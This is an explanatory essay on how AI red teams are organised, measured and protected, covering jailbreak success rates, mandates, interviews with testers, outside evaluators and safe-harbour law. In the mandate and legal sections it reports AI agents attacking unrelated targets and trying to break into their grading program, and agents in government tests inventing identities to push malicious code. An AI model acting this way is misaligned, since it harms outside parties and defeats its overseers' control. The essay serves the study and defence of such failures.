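# How red teams for AI are organised: authority, incentives and the recording of failures

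## What an AI red team is and how its results are measured

An AI red team is a group of people, or sometimes a program, that tries to make an AI system fail so that its owner can learn from the failure. For example, a chatbot might give instructions for making a weapon, or an assistant reading a customer's email might obey a command that a stranger has hidden in it. The people who build or defend the system are called the blue team, and the organisation that commissions the test is called the sponsor. In AI the sponsor is usually the developer, so the red team and the blue team often have the same employer.

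The terms came to AI from computer security, which took them from the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. Other accounts start with American simulations during the Cold War, where red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency set teams to probe classified computer systems for weaknesses, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to do much the same. Few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, volunteers at the hacker conference DEF CON attacked language models in the largest such exercise up to then.

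In computer security, the red team's job was fairly well settled. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, describes a red team with authority to imitate an adversary, a blue team that defends over a significant period, and a neutral "white team" that referees. Success is also fairly clear in security, since the attackers either reached the server or didn't, but whether a chatbot's answer counts as a failure is a matter of judgement. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported from a workshop on AI testing that participants saw no established best practice, and that it remained unclear what "breaking" a model means.

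### Forms of red team

An internal team consists of employees, who understand how the models work and have secure jobs. But Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), who all worked at Microsoft's research arm, point out in *AI Red-Teaming is a Sociotechnical System. Now What?* that employees may be unable to refuse an assignment, and that non-disclosure agreements may keep them from raising a concern in public. Contracted outsiders range from specialists to people with no training. OpenAI sought help from more than 50 experts before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, while Anthropic enlisted several hundred crowdworkers for an early model and told them to make it behave badly.

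A public contest opens a system to many testers for a fixed time. More than 2,000 volunteers took part in one at DEF CON in 2023. A standing bounty has no closing date, and the developer promises to pay for each finding it accepts from anyone who meets the conditions. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test models on behalf of the state, generally with access the developer has agreed to give. An automated attacker is a program, usually itself a language model, that writes attacks, examines the replies and tries again.

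The results a sponsor gets depend a good deal on which of these it picks. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six early exercises by or with large AI companies. In two of them, testing lasted six or seven months before release. Crowdworkers and contest visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and with so little time, some testers kept returning to whatever kind of harm was easy to produce. Automated attackers miss kinds of offence that are absent from existing collections of offensive text, because the classifier that decides whether a reply is offensive was trained on those collections.

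### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose a bank wants to test an assistant that answers customers' questions about their accounts. The exercise begins with the risk hypothesis that a customer can get the assistant to reveal another customer's balance. To test this, the bank has to decide which version of the model to use, which safeguards to switch on, what the imagined attacker knows, and what counts as success. Feffer and colleagues begin their checklist for future exercises with questions like these, along with the question of why the sponsor chose this risk over others. That choice is a prediction about what will go wrong, and any mistake in it affects the rest of the exercise.

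The testers then work within agreed limits, trying approaches such as direct requests, false identities and long conversations that drift towards the subject. CSET suggests running the same attempts on a version without safeguards. If the unprotected version doesn't reveal balances either, the bank has learned little about its safeguards.

For each success, the testers record the input, the model version and settings, the reply, and how often the same input works when they repeat it. The blue team then chooses a fix. It can retrain the model to refuse, add a filter that checks replies before they go out, or change the system so that the assistant can look up only the logged-in user's account. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI red teams concentrate on the model and neglect the system around it. They are clearly right in a case like this one, where the most dependable fix is to restrict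 which accounts the assistant can look up.

To retest a fix, the red team has to repeat the original attack, try variants of it, and check that the fix hasn't caused new problems, such as an assistant that refuses to tell customers their own balance. Language models also give different answers to the same input, so the team has to repeat each attack many times. If an attack still works 5 percent of the time after the fix, there is a 77 percent chance (0.95⁵) that five repeat attempts will all fail, in which case the bank will probably conclude that the problem is gone. The testers need 59 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing such an attack succeed at least once.

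### The sponsor's conflict of interest

Most questions about how to organise a red team arise because the sponsor who pays for the test also has to deal with the consequences of what it finds. A serious failure means engineering work, and perhaps a delayed release or a record that a court or a journalist will read later. A test that finds nothing causes the sponsor less trouble, and the sponsor can make that outcome more likely without any dishonesty by setting a narrow scope, a short deadline or a vague definition of success.

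All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. The researchers suspect that an internal team may never recommend such a drastic step, while outsiders who might recommend it have no power to carry it out. The result does not prove that the tests changed nothing.

The researchers found their cases through public reports, and a developer that cancelled a model after a bad test would have had little reason to report it publicly. In some cases the fixes may also have been good enough. Sponsors do have reasons to want bad news. Gillespie and colleagues note that business customers will pay for a chatbot that behaves, so a developer has a financial reason to find the failures its customers would notice. That incentive is weaker when the harm falls on people who aren't customers.

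The same study shows how little the early exercises had in common. Only three of the six came with published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one sponsor released its full set of 38,961 attacks. Sponsors usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what experts or computing time cost. Feffer and colleagues also read 104 research papers and found similar variation. Of those papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nearly everyone rejects, such as leaks of private data. The study found no agreement on what a red team should test or report, or on who should be on it.

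Later reviews have mostly made that picture more precise. CSET added that the result of an exercise is a snapshot under particular conditions, which sponsors and the public tend to mistake for an assurance. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) covers 228 exercises and methods and includes an experiment. It lists thirteen ways in which the instructions to testers alone differ, from the breadth of the risk to the form of the reward. With so much variation, finding out which design works better requires a way to compare results.

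### Comparing two red teams

Red team results are usually reported as an attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an attempt and what counted as a success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from research on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. The inventors of one jailbreak method reported that it succeeded on 89 percent of harmful requests, compared with 31 percent for an established method. But they had allowed the established method one answer per request, and had picked the most promising of 392 answers for their own. An attack that works 1 percent of the time will work at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 percent.

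Chouldechova and colleagues then sent harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2, without a jailbreak. They sent each request 50 times, at a setting that makes the model's answers more random, and for 83 percent of the requests at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in a large earlier comparison had scored 88 percent on that model, though with a somewhat different judge.

The judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, is a source of error in its own right. If a share α of a model's answers is truly harmful, the measured rate will on average be

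measured rate = (share of harmful answers caught) × α + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − α).

If two models both give harmful answers half the time, a judge that is right 80 percent of the time on each can still make one look safer. This would happen if the judge flagged 76 percent of the first model's harmful answers and 16 percent of its harmless ones, but 90 percent and 30 percent of the second model's. The measured rate of harmful answers would then be 46 percent for the first model and 60 percent for the second.

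Even an accurate attack success rate can be misleading, because it doesn't measure how many different failures a team found. Suppose team X attacks a system 1,000 times and succeeds 100 times, always in the same way, while team Y attacks it 200 times and succeeds 10 times, in eight different ways. X's success rate is 10 percent and Y's is 5 percent, but Y found eight distinct failures, or one per 25 attempts, while X found only one in 1,000 attempts. A single repair would fix everything X found. Yet a contest that paid for each success would give X ten times as much money as Y.

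X's work has some value. If X used the same attack throughout, the sponsor now knows how often that attack works to within about two percentage points, whereas Y has seen most of its failures only once. The figure of eight also depends on how someone decided which failures count as different. Eight phrasings of one trick are arguably one failure if a single repair stops them all.

*STADS* (2018), a statistical framework for software testing, offers a way to judge which team should keep going. It treats kinds of failure as species and test inputs as specimens, and uses an estimate from ecology in which the chance that the next input reveals a new kind of failure is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs. For X, that is zero. Y's ten successes in eight ways must include six or seven kinds seen once, which gives 3 to 3.5 percent, or one new kind about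 every 30 attempts. This suggests that X's approach has stopped finding new kinds of failure, but it gives the sponsor no information about failures that approach could never reach. The estimate also assumes that later attempts resemble earlier ones, which is more likely to be true of a program than of a person who learns.

Other measures fill in what a count of distinct failures leaves out. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes six for automated attackers:

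- discovery rate, the number of distinct confirmed failures per unit of time
- coverage, the number of risk types in which the attacker found something
- severity
- the false positive rate, which experts estimate by checking a sample
- reproducibility, meaning whether a failure recurs in independent trials
- novelty, the distance from attacks already in public collections

Coverage matters because a good total can hide a whole category of missed failures. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a comparison of AI code reviewers with a security company's scanner, Claude Opus 4.6 found all the reference flaws that let an attacker slip commands into a database, but none of those that involved sending data over an insecure connection. The scanner's findings served as the reference, so the comparison can't reveal what the scanner missed. Severity can reverse a ranking. If Y's eight failures are rude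 remarks and X's one is a usable weapon recipe, X did the more important work. False positives do the most damage where real successes are rare. A judge that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless answers will produce about six "successes" in 200 attempts on a system that never failed, compared with Y's total of ten.

### Estimating the failures nobody found

All these measures cover only failures that somebody found, but a sponsor deciding whether to release a system also wants to know how many remain. Biologists estimate the number of frogs in a pond by catching and marking some, releasing them, then catching a second batch and counting how many are marked. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, proposed using this method on security flaws, with independent teams of testers in place of the two catches.

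If one team finds n₁ failures, another finds n₂, and m failures appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m.

Suppose the first team finds 40 failures and the second finds 30, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30 percent. If it also found 30 percent of the failures the first team missed, its 30 failures are 30 percent of the total, so the total is 100. Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, which leaves 42 undiscovered. A standard correction for small samples, ((n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1)) − 1, lowers the estimated total slightly, to 97.

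The estimate depends on that "equally good". Two teams with the same training and the same favourite tricks will find the same failures, which raises m and lowers N. Had the overlap been 24, the estimate would be 50, of which the teams would already know 46, and the sponsor would think the job nearly done. Some failures may also lie where neither team looks. If both teams test only in English, n₁, n₂ and m would be the same whether there were ten failures in other languages or a thousand.

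Briand, El Emam and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested capture-recapture estimates on data from software professionals at NASA who had read documents with a known number of defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. An estimate from two red teams falls in that range. More elaborate versions allow for some defects being harder to find than others, but as Theodoro (2026) notes in reviewing the method in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, any such estimate needs an assumption, which the data cannot test, about how the lists depend on one another.

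The formula can also overestimate the number of failures. If the sponsor tells one team to look for privacy failures and the other to look for dangerous advice, the overlap shrinks regardless of how many failures remain, and if there is no overlap (m = 0), the formula gives no answer. The overlap also looks too small when two teams describe the same failure in different words and nobody notices. So a sponsor who wants the estimate has to give both teams the same scope, keep them from sharing notes, and pay both for any failure they both find. Geer advised using at least three independent teams. Choosing people who think differently also helps, but even when such teams have had the same scope, the result is best read as a rough minimum.

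## The mandate: what testers may break, when, and who must listen

A sponsor can compare two red teams, or combine their lists of failures, only if both teams had the same job. The mandate defines that job. Part of it is the rules of engagement, the written agreement on what testers may do, to which systems, for how long, and who can stop them. The rest sets out who receives the findings, whether the findings can delay a release, and who must reply. Sponsors have a more immediate reason to take care over the rules of engagement than over the handling of findings, because a test that damages a live system causes trouble at once, while an unanswered report causes none until something goes wrong.

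### What the agreement has to settle

A bank may want to know whether its assistant will reveal one customer's balance to another. If the testers are allowed to attack only the language model, they won't discover that the assistant can look up every account in the database. Letting them attack everything may mean they read real customers' balances, so the bank would do better to build them a copy with invented customers. The bank also has to decide which methods to allow. A real thief might phone the help desk and pretend to be an employee, or send so many requests that the system slows down, and the bank may not want testers to do either on a working day.

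Someone has to be able to halt the test if it starts to harm real customers. That power is easy to misuse, since a product manager who holds it could also stop a test to protect the launch date. The agreement can make misuse harder by listing the grounds for a halt and giving the decision to someone outside the product team. It can also require the testers to report whatever they found before the halt.

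An AI agent under test may go beyond what anyone agreed. According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading their work, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. Similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic. An agreement between people does nothing to prevent this, so the sponsor of such a test also has to restrict what the agent can reach, and someone who can switch it off has to be watching.

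The bank still has to decide what happens after the test. The testers could report to the head of the assistant project, who has promised the board a launch in March, or to the bank's risk officer, who has made no such promise. The bank could treat a serious finding as advice, or delay the launch until someone has dealt with it. It could also require a named executive to answer every serious finding in writing, with a repair, a date for one, or a reason for accepting the risk. Each answer takes about an hour to write. Some executives will dislike the requirement because, if balances leak a year later, there will be a record of who knew about the problem.

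### Duties of the sponsor and the red team

Computer security teams have had decades to work out such agreements, and Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teams should adopt them. They start from an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on security red teams. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which a security team and its host agree on the rules. This gap may be less serious than it looks, because many of those papers probably describe academics attacking a model on their own computers, with no host to negotiate with. But skipping this stage would work badly inside a company, where several departments may want some things left untested.

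Sinha and colleagues set out the duties in pairs, so that each side can hold the other to something.

| Matter | Sponsor's duties | Red team's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and goals | State the scope, the outcomes wanted, the attackers that matter most, and the evidence the testers should hand over | Advise on the rules from experience, then follow them and give priority to the sponsor's goals |
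| Conduct | Give reasonable legal protection to testers who act in good faith | Act in good faith and stay within the agreed bounds |
| Publication | Set a disclosure policy and let testers publish after a period of grace | Report flaws in the way the policy lays down |
| Warning others affected | Settle whose job this is, do it if it falls to the sponsor, and keep the testers informed | Do it if the job is theirs, and otherwise ask about progress |

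The duty to warn others matters because other developers may release models with the same flaw. Researchers once found a way to extract training data from a language model and told OpenAI, which fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same flaw. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this. They also expect testers to do more than list successful attacks. Testers should demonstrate each flaw and argue fairly for how much it matters, and the sponsor should work with them on a repair.

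This arrangement is sensible, but it leaves out the hardest questions about authority. The paired duties don't include delaying a release, explaining why a finding was rejected, or limiting who may halt a test. The advice to put the sponsor's goals first also suits security better than AI. When attackers break into a company's servers, the company is usually among the victims, so it and its testers want much the same thing. Sinha and colleagues note that security red teams have mainly dealt with harm to organisations, whereas AI systems can also harm their users and society. If a sponsor wants above all to launch on time, a good red team may need to obstruct that goal.

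Other researchers reject the comparison because they think AI differs in kind from ordinary software, and that security's rules would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. They prefer separate disclosure centres and bounty programmes for AI. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route into a system, whether it runs through the model or the software around it. That is a strong argument for giving testers a wide scope, but it doesn't settle what should happen after they find a flaw. Programmers can repair many security flaws with a small change to the code, but many known weaknesses of AI models have no repair. For example, researchers have spent more than a decade trying to defend classifiers against images altered to fool them, with little progress.

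Sinha and colleagues accept this, and recommend layers of defence around the model and longer timetables for disclosure. It also affects how a sponsor should word a release condition. If a developer promised not to release a chatbot until nobody could talk it out of its safeguards, it would probably never release one. A usable condition includes a tolerable rate of successful attacks and a way to check it. Suppose the developer will accept an attack that works less than once in 1,000 attempts. By the same calculation as for the bank's retest, the testers need 2,995 attempts in a row without a success to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below that limit. If the developer allows time for only 200 attempts, the testers can't reach that level of confidence.

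### Interviews with red teamers in China

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) examines how mandates work in practice through interviews with 17 people in China who tested generative AI for harmful behaviour or worked closely with such testing. Some worked for technology companies, others for outsourcing firms, universities or government projects. Their products included a social media bot, a virtual fitting room, a teaching system for schools and a psychological therapy app.

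Most of the testing came late. Eleven interviewees described tests that began after the software was built, and four described tests just before public release. (These total 15, presumably because the researchers left out the two early interviews.) By then the developers had made their main decisions, and a serious finding could mean redoing expensive work.

A tester at an outsourcing firm recalled feeling this pressure from the start of one exercise. On the fifth day the tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win, since that "would avoid a lot of potential trouble later on". The same person described a government project in which six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. The difference in rank may matter more than the difference in numbers, because each time the juniors succeeded, they had to tell people well above them that their design was faulty. Another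 red team consisted of four part-time interns.

In a project on weather prediction software, another outsourced tester and colleagues got into the system through a back door, paused the sensors that supplied the AI and produced false disaster warnings. The leaders at first liked the warnings and thought of using them to promote the product on social media. When they understood the consequences, they were furious and ordered the team to stop, and more hints followed that its approach was "unsustainable". The flaw was in the architecture, and the defenders could not repair it. If the sensors were in public use, pausing them was a good reason to halt the test, and rules of engagement should have forbidden it beforehand, but that would not have justified dropping the finding.

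The virtual fitting room's early results fell short of Apple's requirements for products in its App Store. This put everyone under pressure, and staff joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. But the company couldn't solve the problem by pressuring its testers, because the requirements were Apple's.

One of the three dynamics Ren and colleagues draw from such accounts is organisational resistance, in which a red team finds a serious flaw and the organisation refuses to make the necessary change. They attribute this partly to the money already spent and partly to the fact that a finding can cast doubt on the people who made the decisions. The weather project is their clearest example.

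The term "organisational mediocracy" describes settling for the regulatory minimum. An organisation in this state accepts that a problem exists but deals only with the worst of it. An engineer at an online shopping company said regulators were unlikely to single the company out because violations were common in the industry, so it would aim to be "the second least" compliant rather than the least. The engineer also thought that being the safest would spoil the customer's experience. Other testers worked from official lists of banned words, which limited what they could look for.

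Organisational inertia is harder to notice because the test appears to go well. The red team finds little only because its circumstances keep it from looking properly. One researcher said that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for flaws in that training, and so try attacks the developers have prepared for. A manager told an outside expert on a government project that there was no point in trying methods already described online, since the engineers would have fixed those weaknesses. A red team is meant to test such assumptions about the blue team's work.

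The power to delay a release would have been useful on the weather project, but it would have done little for the testers who worked through a list of banned words and needed a wider scope, or for the expert who had to leave out known methods. University researchers in the study could also get attention by taking their findings directly to regulators. The researchers contrast this openness with some companies' preference for keeping regulators at a distance.

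The study shows that such pressure exists and how it reaches testers, but not how common it is. The researchers recruited interviewees through social networks and referrals from other interviewees. More than half had under a year's experience of red teaming, and only two were women. Nearly all spoke from the testers' side, so the engineers and leaders they complained about had little chance to explain themselves. The evidence of resistance comes mostly from three people. Two of them worked at outsourcing firms and both mentioned weather warnings, so they may have been describing the same project. A company that answers to Chinese content rules may also settle for the minimum in ways that a European bank wouldn't.

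The study also doesn't measure results, so it can't show whether teams with more authority find more failures. But the interviews suggest one possible reason why none of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined stopped a release: by the time the testers arrived, a bad result had become too expensive to accept.

### Early and late testing

A sponsor that calculates its losses carefully and honestly may still ignore a late finding. Suppose a flaw has a 10 percent chance of causing damage that would cost the sponsor $1 million and its customers another $4 million. The sponsor's own expected loss is $100,000. If a repair costs $10,000 at the design stage, the sponsor will make it. If the same repair costs $300,000 once the product is finished, a sponsor that counts only its own losses will release the product with the flaw. The late repair would still be worth making, because the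 combined expected loss to the sponsor and its customers is $500,000. A red team that arrives at the end therefore needs more authority to get the same flaw fixed, because the repair costs the sponsor more.

This is the main argument for starting early, and Ren and colleagues add that developers may find criticism easier to take while the design is still changing. Majumdar and colleagues go further and want a red team to work on a system from the first idea until its retirement. At the beginning, its members would ask whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do. During design they would question how the parts fit together, and at retirement they would ask what happens to stored data and to users who have to move elsewhere. They think companies that test only what they have already built miss the original point of red teaming. At the bank, a tester in an early design meeting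 might have asked why the assistant needed access to every account.

But nobody can find every failure in a design document, because AI models fail in ways their makers don't predict, and some failures appear only after training. Early results also go out of date, since a developer may retrain a model many times before release, and each round can bring back an old weakness or create a new one. Someone therefore has to test the final version, which is the one customers will use. If a sponsor can pay for only one test, the choice between early and late is difficult. For the bank I would choose the early test, since its worst risk comes from a decision about access. For a chatbot whose dangers come from what it has learned, the late test is probably worth more.

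For the developers of the most advanced models, even a test just before release may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues this from the Hugging Face incident, which arose well before outsiders usually see a model. Developers often use a new model internally long before releasing it, so a model that acts against its developer's wishes could do harm inside the company first. Much also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warning signs, which a test of the model alone won't reveal. Apollo Research has an interest here, as it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing doesn't depend on who makes it, since a test can't prevent an incident that has already happened.

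Outsiders can assess models at that stage. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to their most capable internal model. The pilot covered the risk from AI agents working inside the companies, so it didn't have to wait for a launch.

### Reporting lines and the power to delay a release

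Early testing brings the red team close to the engineers, which has its own drawbacks. Several testers interviewed by Ren and colleagues did the work of both teams. One spent the day reading about new threats, planning and running attacks, and writing up suggested improvements for other departments. Someone who knows the system this well can recommend a repair that will work. But the same person is badly placed to look for flaws in that repair a month later, and may by then have friends on the team that built it.

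A sponsor can decide where testers sit separately from whom they report to. Testers can sit with the engineers, attend their meetings and read their code while a risk officer decides the testers' pay, promotion and the scope of their next test. That arrangement protects them from a product manager who wants the blue team to win. It doesn't stop them from thinking like the developers, so the sponsor also needs some testers who have never met the developers.

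Majumdar and colleagues emphasise cooperation more. They see red teaming as a joint effort to find out, without assigning blame, what an organisation did or failed to do that could lead to a failure. They think the organisation should know about every risk its testers identify, though it needn't deal with them all. But they consider red teaming just for show unless repairs and retests follow.

If a red team can only advise, a manager under pressure can ignore its advice and launch anyway. The power to veto a release would prevent this, but engineers who fear a veto have a reason to keep the testers out of design meetings, show them only finished work and choose their words carefully in any document the testers might read. The team would then be left testing late, when repairs are most expensive and it has the least chance of influencing the design. It would also have to weigh a product's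 benefits against its risks, which its members weren't trained to do, and it would take the blame for every delay. After a few delays, it might become reluctant to use the veto.

This worry is reasonable, but it rests on reasoning about incentives, and the interviews in China are some evidence against it. The testers interviewed there had no power to stop a release, yet most of them still came in only after the software was built, too late to take part in its design.

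A more modest power might avoid the worst of both. A finding above an agreed severity could automatically hold up the release for, say, ten working days. An executive outside the product team could lift the hold sooner, but only by giving written reasons and copying them to the board. A mistaken finding would delay the release by two weeks at most, and an executive could not overrule the testers without the board being told. The weakness is that executives may come to sign these documents without reading them. After a year, the board can at least check how many of the risks they accepted turned into incidents.

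### Outside evaluators and legal requirements

All of these arrangements depend on the sponsor's willingness to keep to them. An outside body can make that more likely if it can publish its findings or if the law gives them some force.

The law so far mostly requires developers to disclose what they do. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest. Developers who sign it undertake to have qualified outsiders evaluate models that may pose serious risks to society, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they look for an evaluator and can't find one. They also undertake to go ahead with a model only if they themselves judge its risks acceptable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and state how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, though a developer could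 comply by stating that none did. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both apply from $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare, though start-ups dispute that this spares them the burden.

Amodei (2026) proposed a stricter law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. It would make developers assess their risks, submit to testing and auditing, and accept evaluators inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. It would also limit how fast AI may be used to improve AI and let the government block risky training. In an essay two months earlier, Amodei said these evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. The arrangement is modelled on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside large banks.

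Anthropic has begun to do this voluntarily. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. It also noted that companies had pledged in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work and can't veto what it publishes, but can require it to remove certain categories of information.

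METR had already shown that an outsider's objections can get an answer. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, but found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support it. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published its original review alongside an updated one so that readers could see what had changed. METR was reviewing evidence rather than attacking a system, but a red team could use the same procedure for its own findings.

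Later in the year, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but disagreed about the company's own early-warning threshold, which METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed. Such a threshold works only if somebody declares that a model has crossed it, and under a voluntary framework the developer decides whether to declare it.

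The power to publish was also limited in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) kept its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it did so. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

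OpenAI has also allowed outside testing. In October 2026 METR published weaknesses that testers with deep access had found in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents, and OpenAI extended its monitoring.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, partly because METR has too few staff and too many friends at the companies it examines. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The more serious objection is that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. By contrast, a bank can't remove its supervisors after a critical report, because the law put them there. Amodei's proposed legislation could answer that objection if it gave evaluators a right to stay.

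A law would still need some standard for the evaluators to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can "verify" or "audit" very much yet, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report test scores, but it is hard to tell whether a model has become safer or has merely been trained to pass the tests. A bank supervisor can compare a bank's capital with a required figure, but an evaluator with the power to delay an AI release would often have to rely on judgement. The evaluator would need to publish enough of the evidence for other people to challenge that judgement.

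## Protecting testers from penalty

A tester with a wide mandate may still hold back if they are likely to be penalised for a finding. People who test a public chatbot without an invitation risk a lawsuit and, in rare cases, prosecution. The developer can also close their accounts or leave them out of its next project. Employees who test their own company's systems risk their careers. Each penalty has a different remedy, and a tester protected from one is often still exposed to the others.

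The usual remedy in computer security is a safe harbour, a promise not to sue, prosecute or suspend testers who act in good faith and keep to stated conditions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI developers voluntarily make two such promises. The legal safe harbour would protect testers from lawsuits, and the technical one would protect them from account suspensions.

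### How the fear of a penalty changes what people test

The 23 researchers behind the proposal drew on their own experience and on conversations with colleagues. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, and Midjourney had done so most often. One artist was investigating whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing works, and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also banned credit cards and email addresses, which made it harder to open a new account.

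An account suspension usually hurts a researcher more than it hurts someone who wants to misuse the model. Suppose a researcher does all their work through one account and would lose $20,000 worth of work if it were suspended. A 5 percent chance of suspension then costs the researcher $1,000 on average, which may be more than the finding is worth to them. A scammer who wants help with an email would lose a $20 subscription, so the same risk costs them $1 on average.

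Longpre and colleagues describe how researchers adapt to the risk of being penalised. Some choose milder attacks, or test text when images would be more revealing. Others wait for someone else to go first, or show their results only to close contacts. Much of the research concentrated on Meta's Llama 2, which people could run on their own computers without an account, and on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax. A developer that enforces its terms strictly may therefore appear to have a safer model only because fewer people have tested it.

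This evidence is informal and, as the researchers acknowledge, leaves out everyone who was too worried to start testing, so it can't show how many tests never happened.

### Lawsuits

Two American laws cause most of the concern. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who enters a computer without authorisation or exceeds their authorised access. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who gets around a technical barrier protecting a copyrighted work. Violating either law can also be a crime. The concern has some basis, since OpenAI argued in its copyright dispute with the *New York Times* that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

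Under the legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to bring or threaten legal action against anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. Four more specific promises support this one:

- The developer treats the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws. This removes the basis of a claim that the tester had no permission.
- It gives up claims under Section 1201, which need a separate promise because they concern getting past a technical barrier.
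- It waives any of its own terms that would forbid the research, though only for that purpose. Without this, it could still sue for breach of contract.
- If somebody else sues the tester, the developer will make it known that the tester acted in good faith.

In return, testers test only the systems on the developer's list, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They must not disrupt the service or look for other people's data. If they find any, they must stop, report it and delete their copies. For example, a tester who got a bank's assistant to reveal one stranger's balance could not collect a hundred more to make the report more striking.

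The value of these protections depends on who decides whether a tester acted in good faith. In early 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this. A researcher who embarrassed either company would have had to rely on that company to judge the matter fairly, which a safe harbour is meant to avoid. Longpre and colleagues consider removing that discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. Testers would then have to justify their actions if a dispute reached court.

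Lawmakers can make a different mistake by judging the results of a test instead of the tester's conduct. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), from disclose.io, a project that promotes safe harbours, describes a Latvian draft law that went out for comment in July 2026. It would let researchers probe important computer systems as long as they didn't overburden the systems or endanger their operation. The draft doesn't consider intent, so a researcher who probed gently could lose protection if a fragile system crashed. The draft would also leave Latvia's criminal law unchanged, and the note explaining why researchers would be safe from it binds neither prosecutors nor courts.

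A developer's promise of safe harbour doesn't bind outsiders either. *Policy Pulse* also reports that in July 2026, AI agents in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute took unsanctioned actions against real systems in 10 of 122 runs. One agent invented identities and tried to persuade a volunteer on a public software project to accept malicious code. A safe harbour from the model's developer would not have stopped that volunteer from complaining to the police.

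A court ruling from August 2026 gives testers a legal reason to restrict what their agents can reach. In a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, a federal appeals court treated an AI agent as a tool, so a user who directs an agent to a website is the one accessing it under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. By the same reasoning, whoever runs an automated attacker will probably be legally responsible for what it accesses. The ruling left open whether Amazon could sue on other grounds, such as breach of contract.

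### Prosecution and copyright law

A company's promise not to sue does not protect testers from criminal prosecution. In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to improve security or safety.

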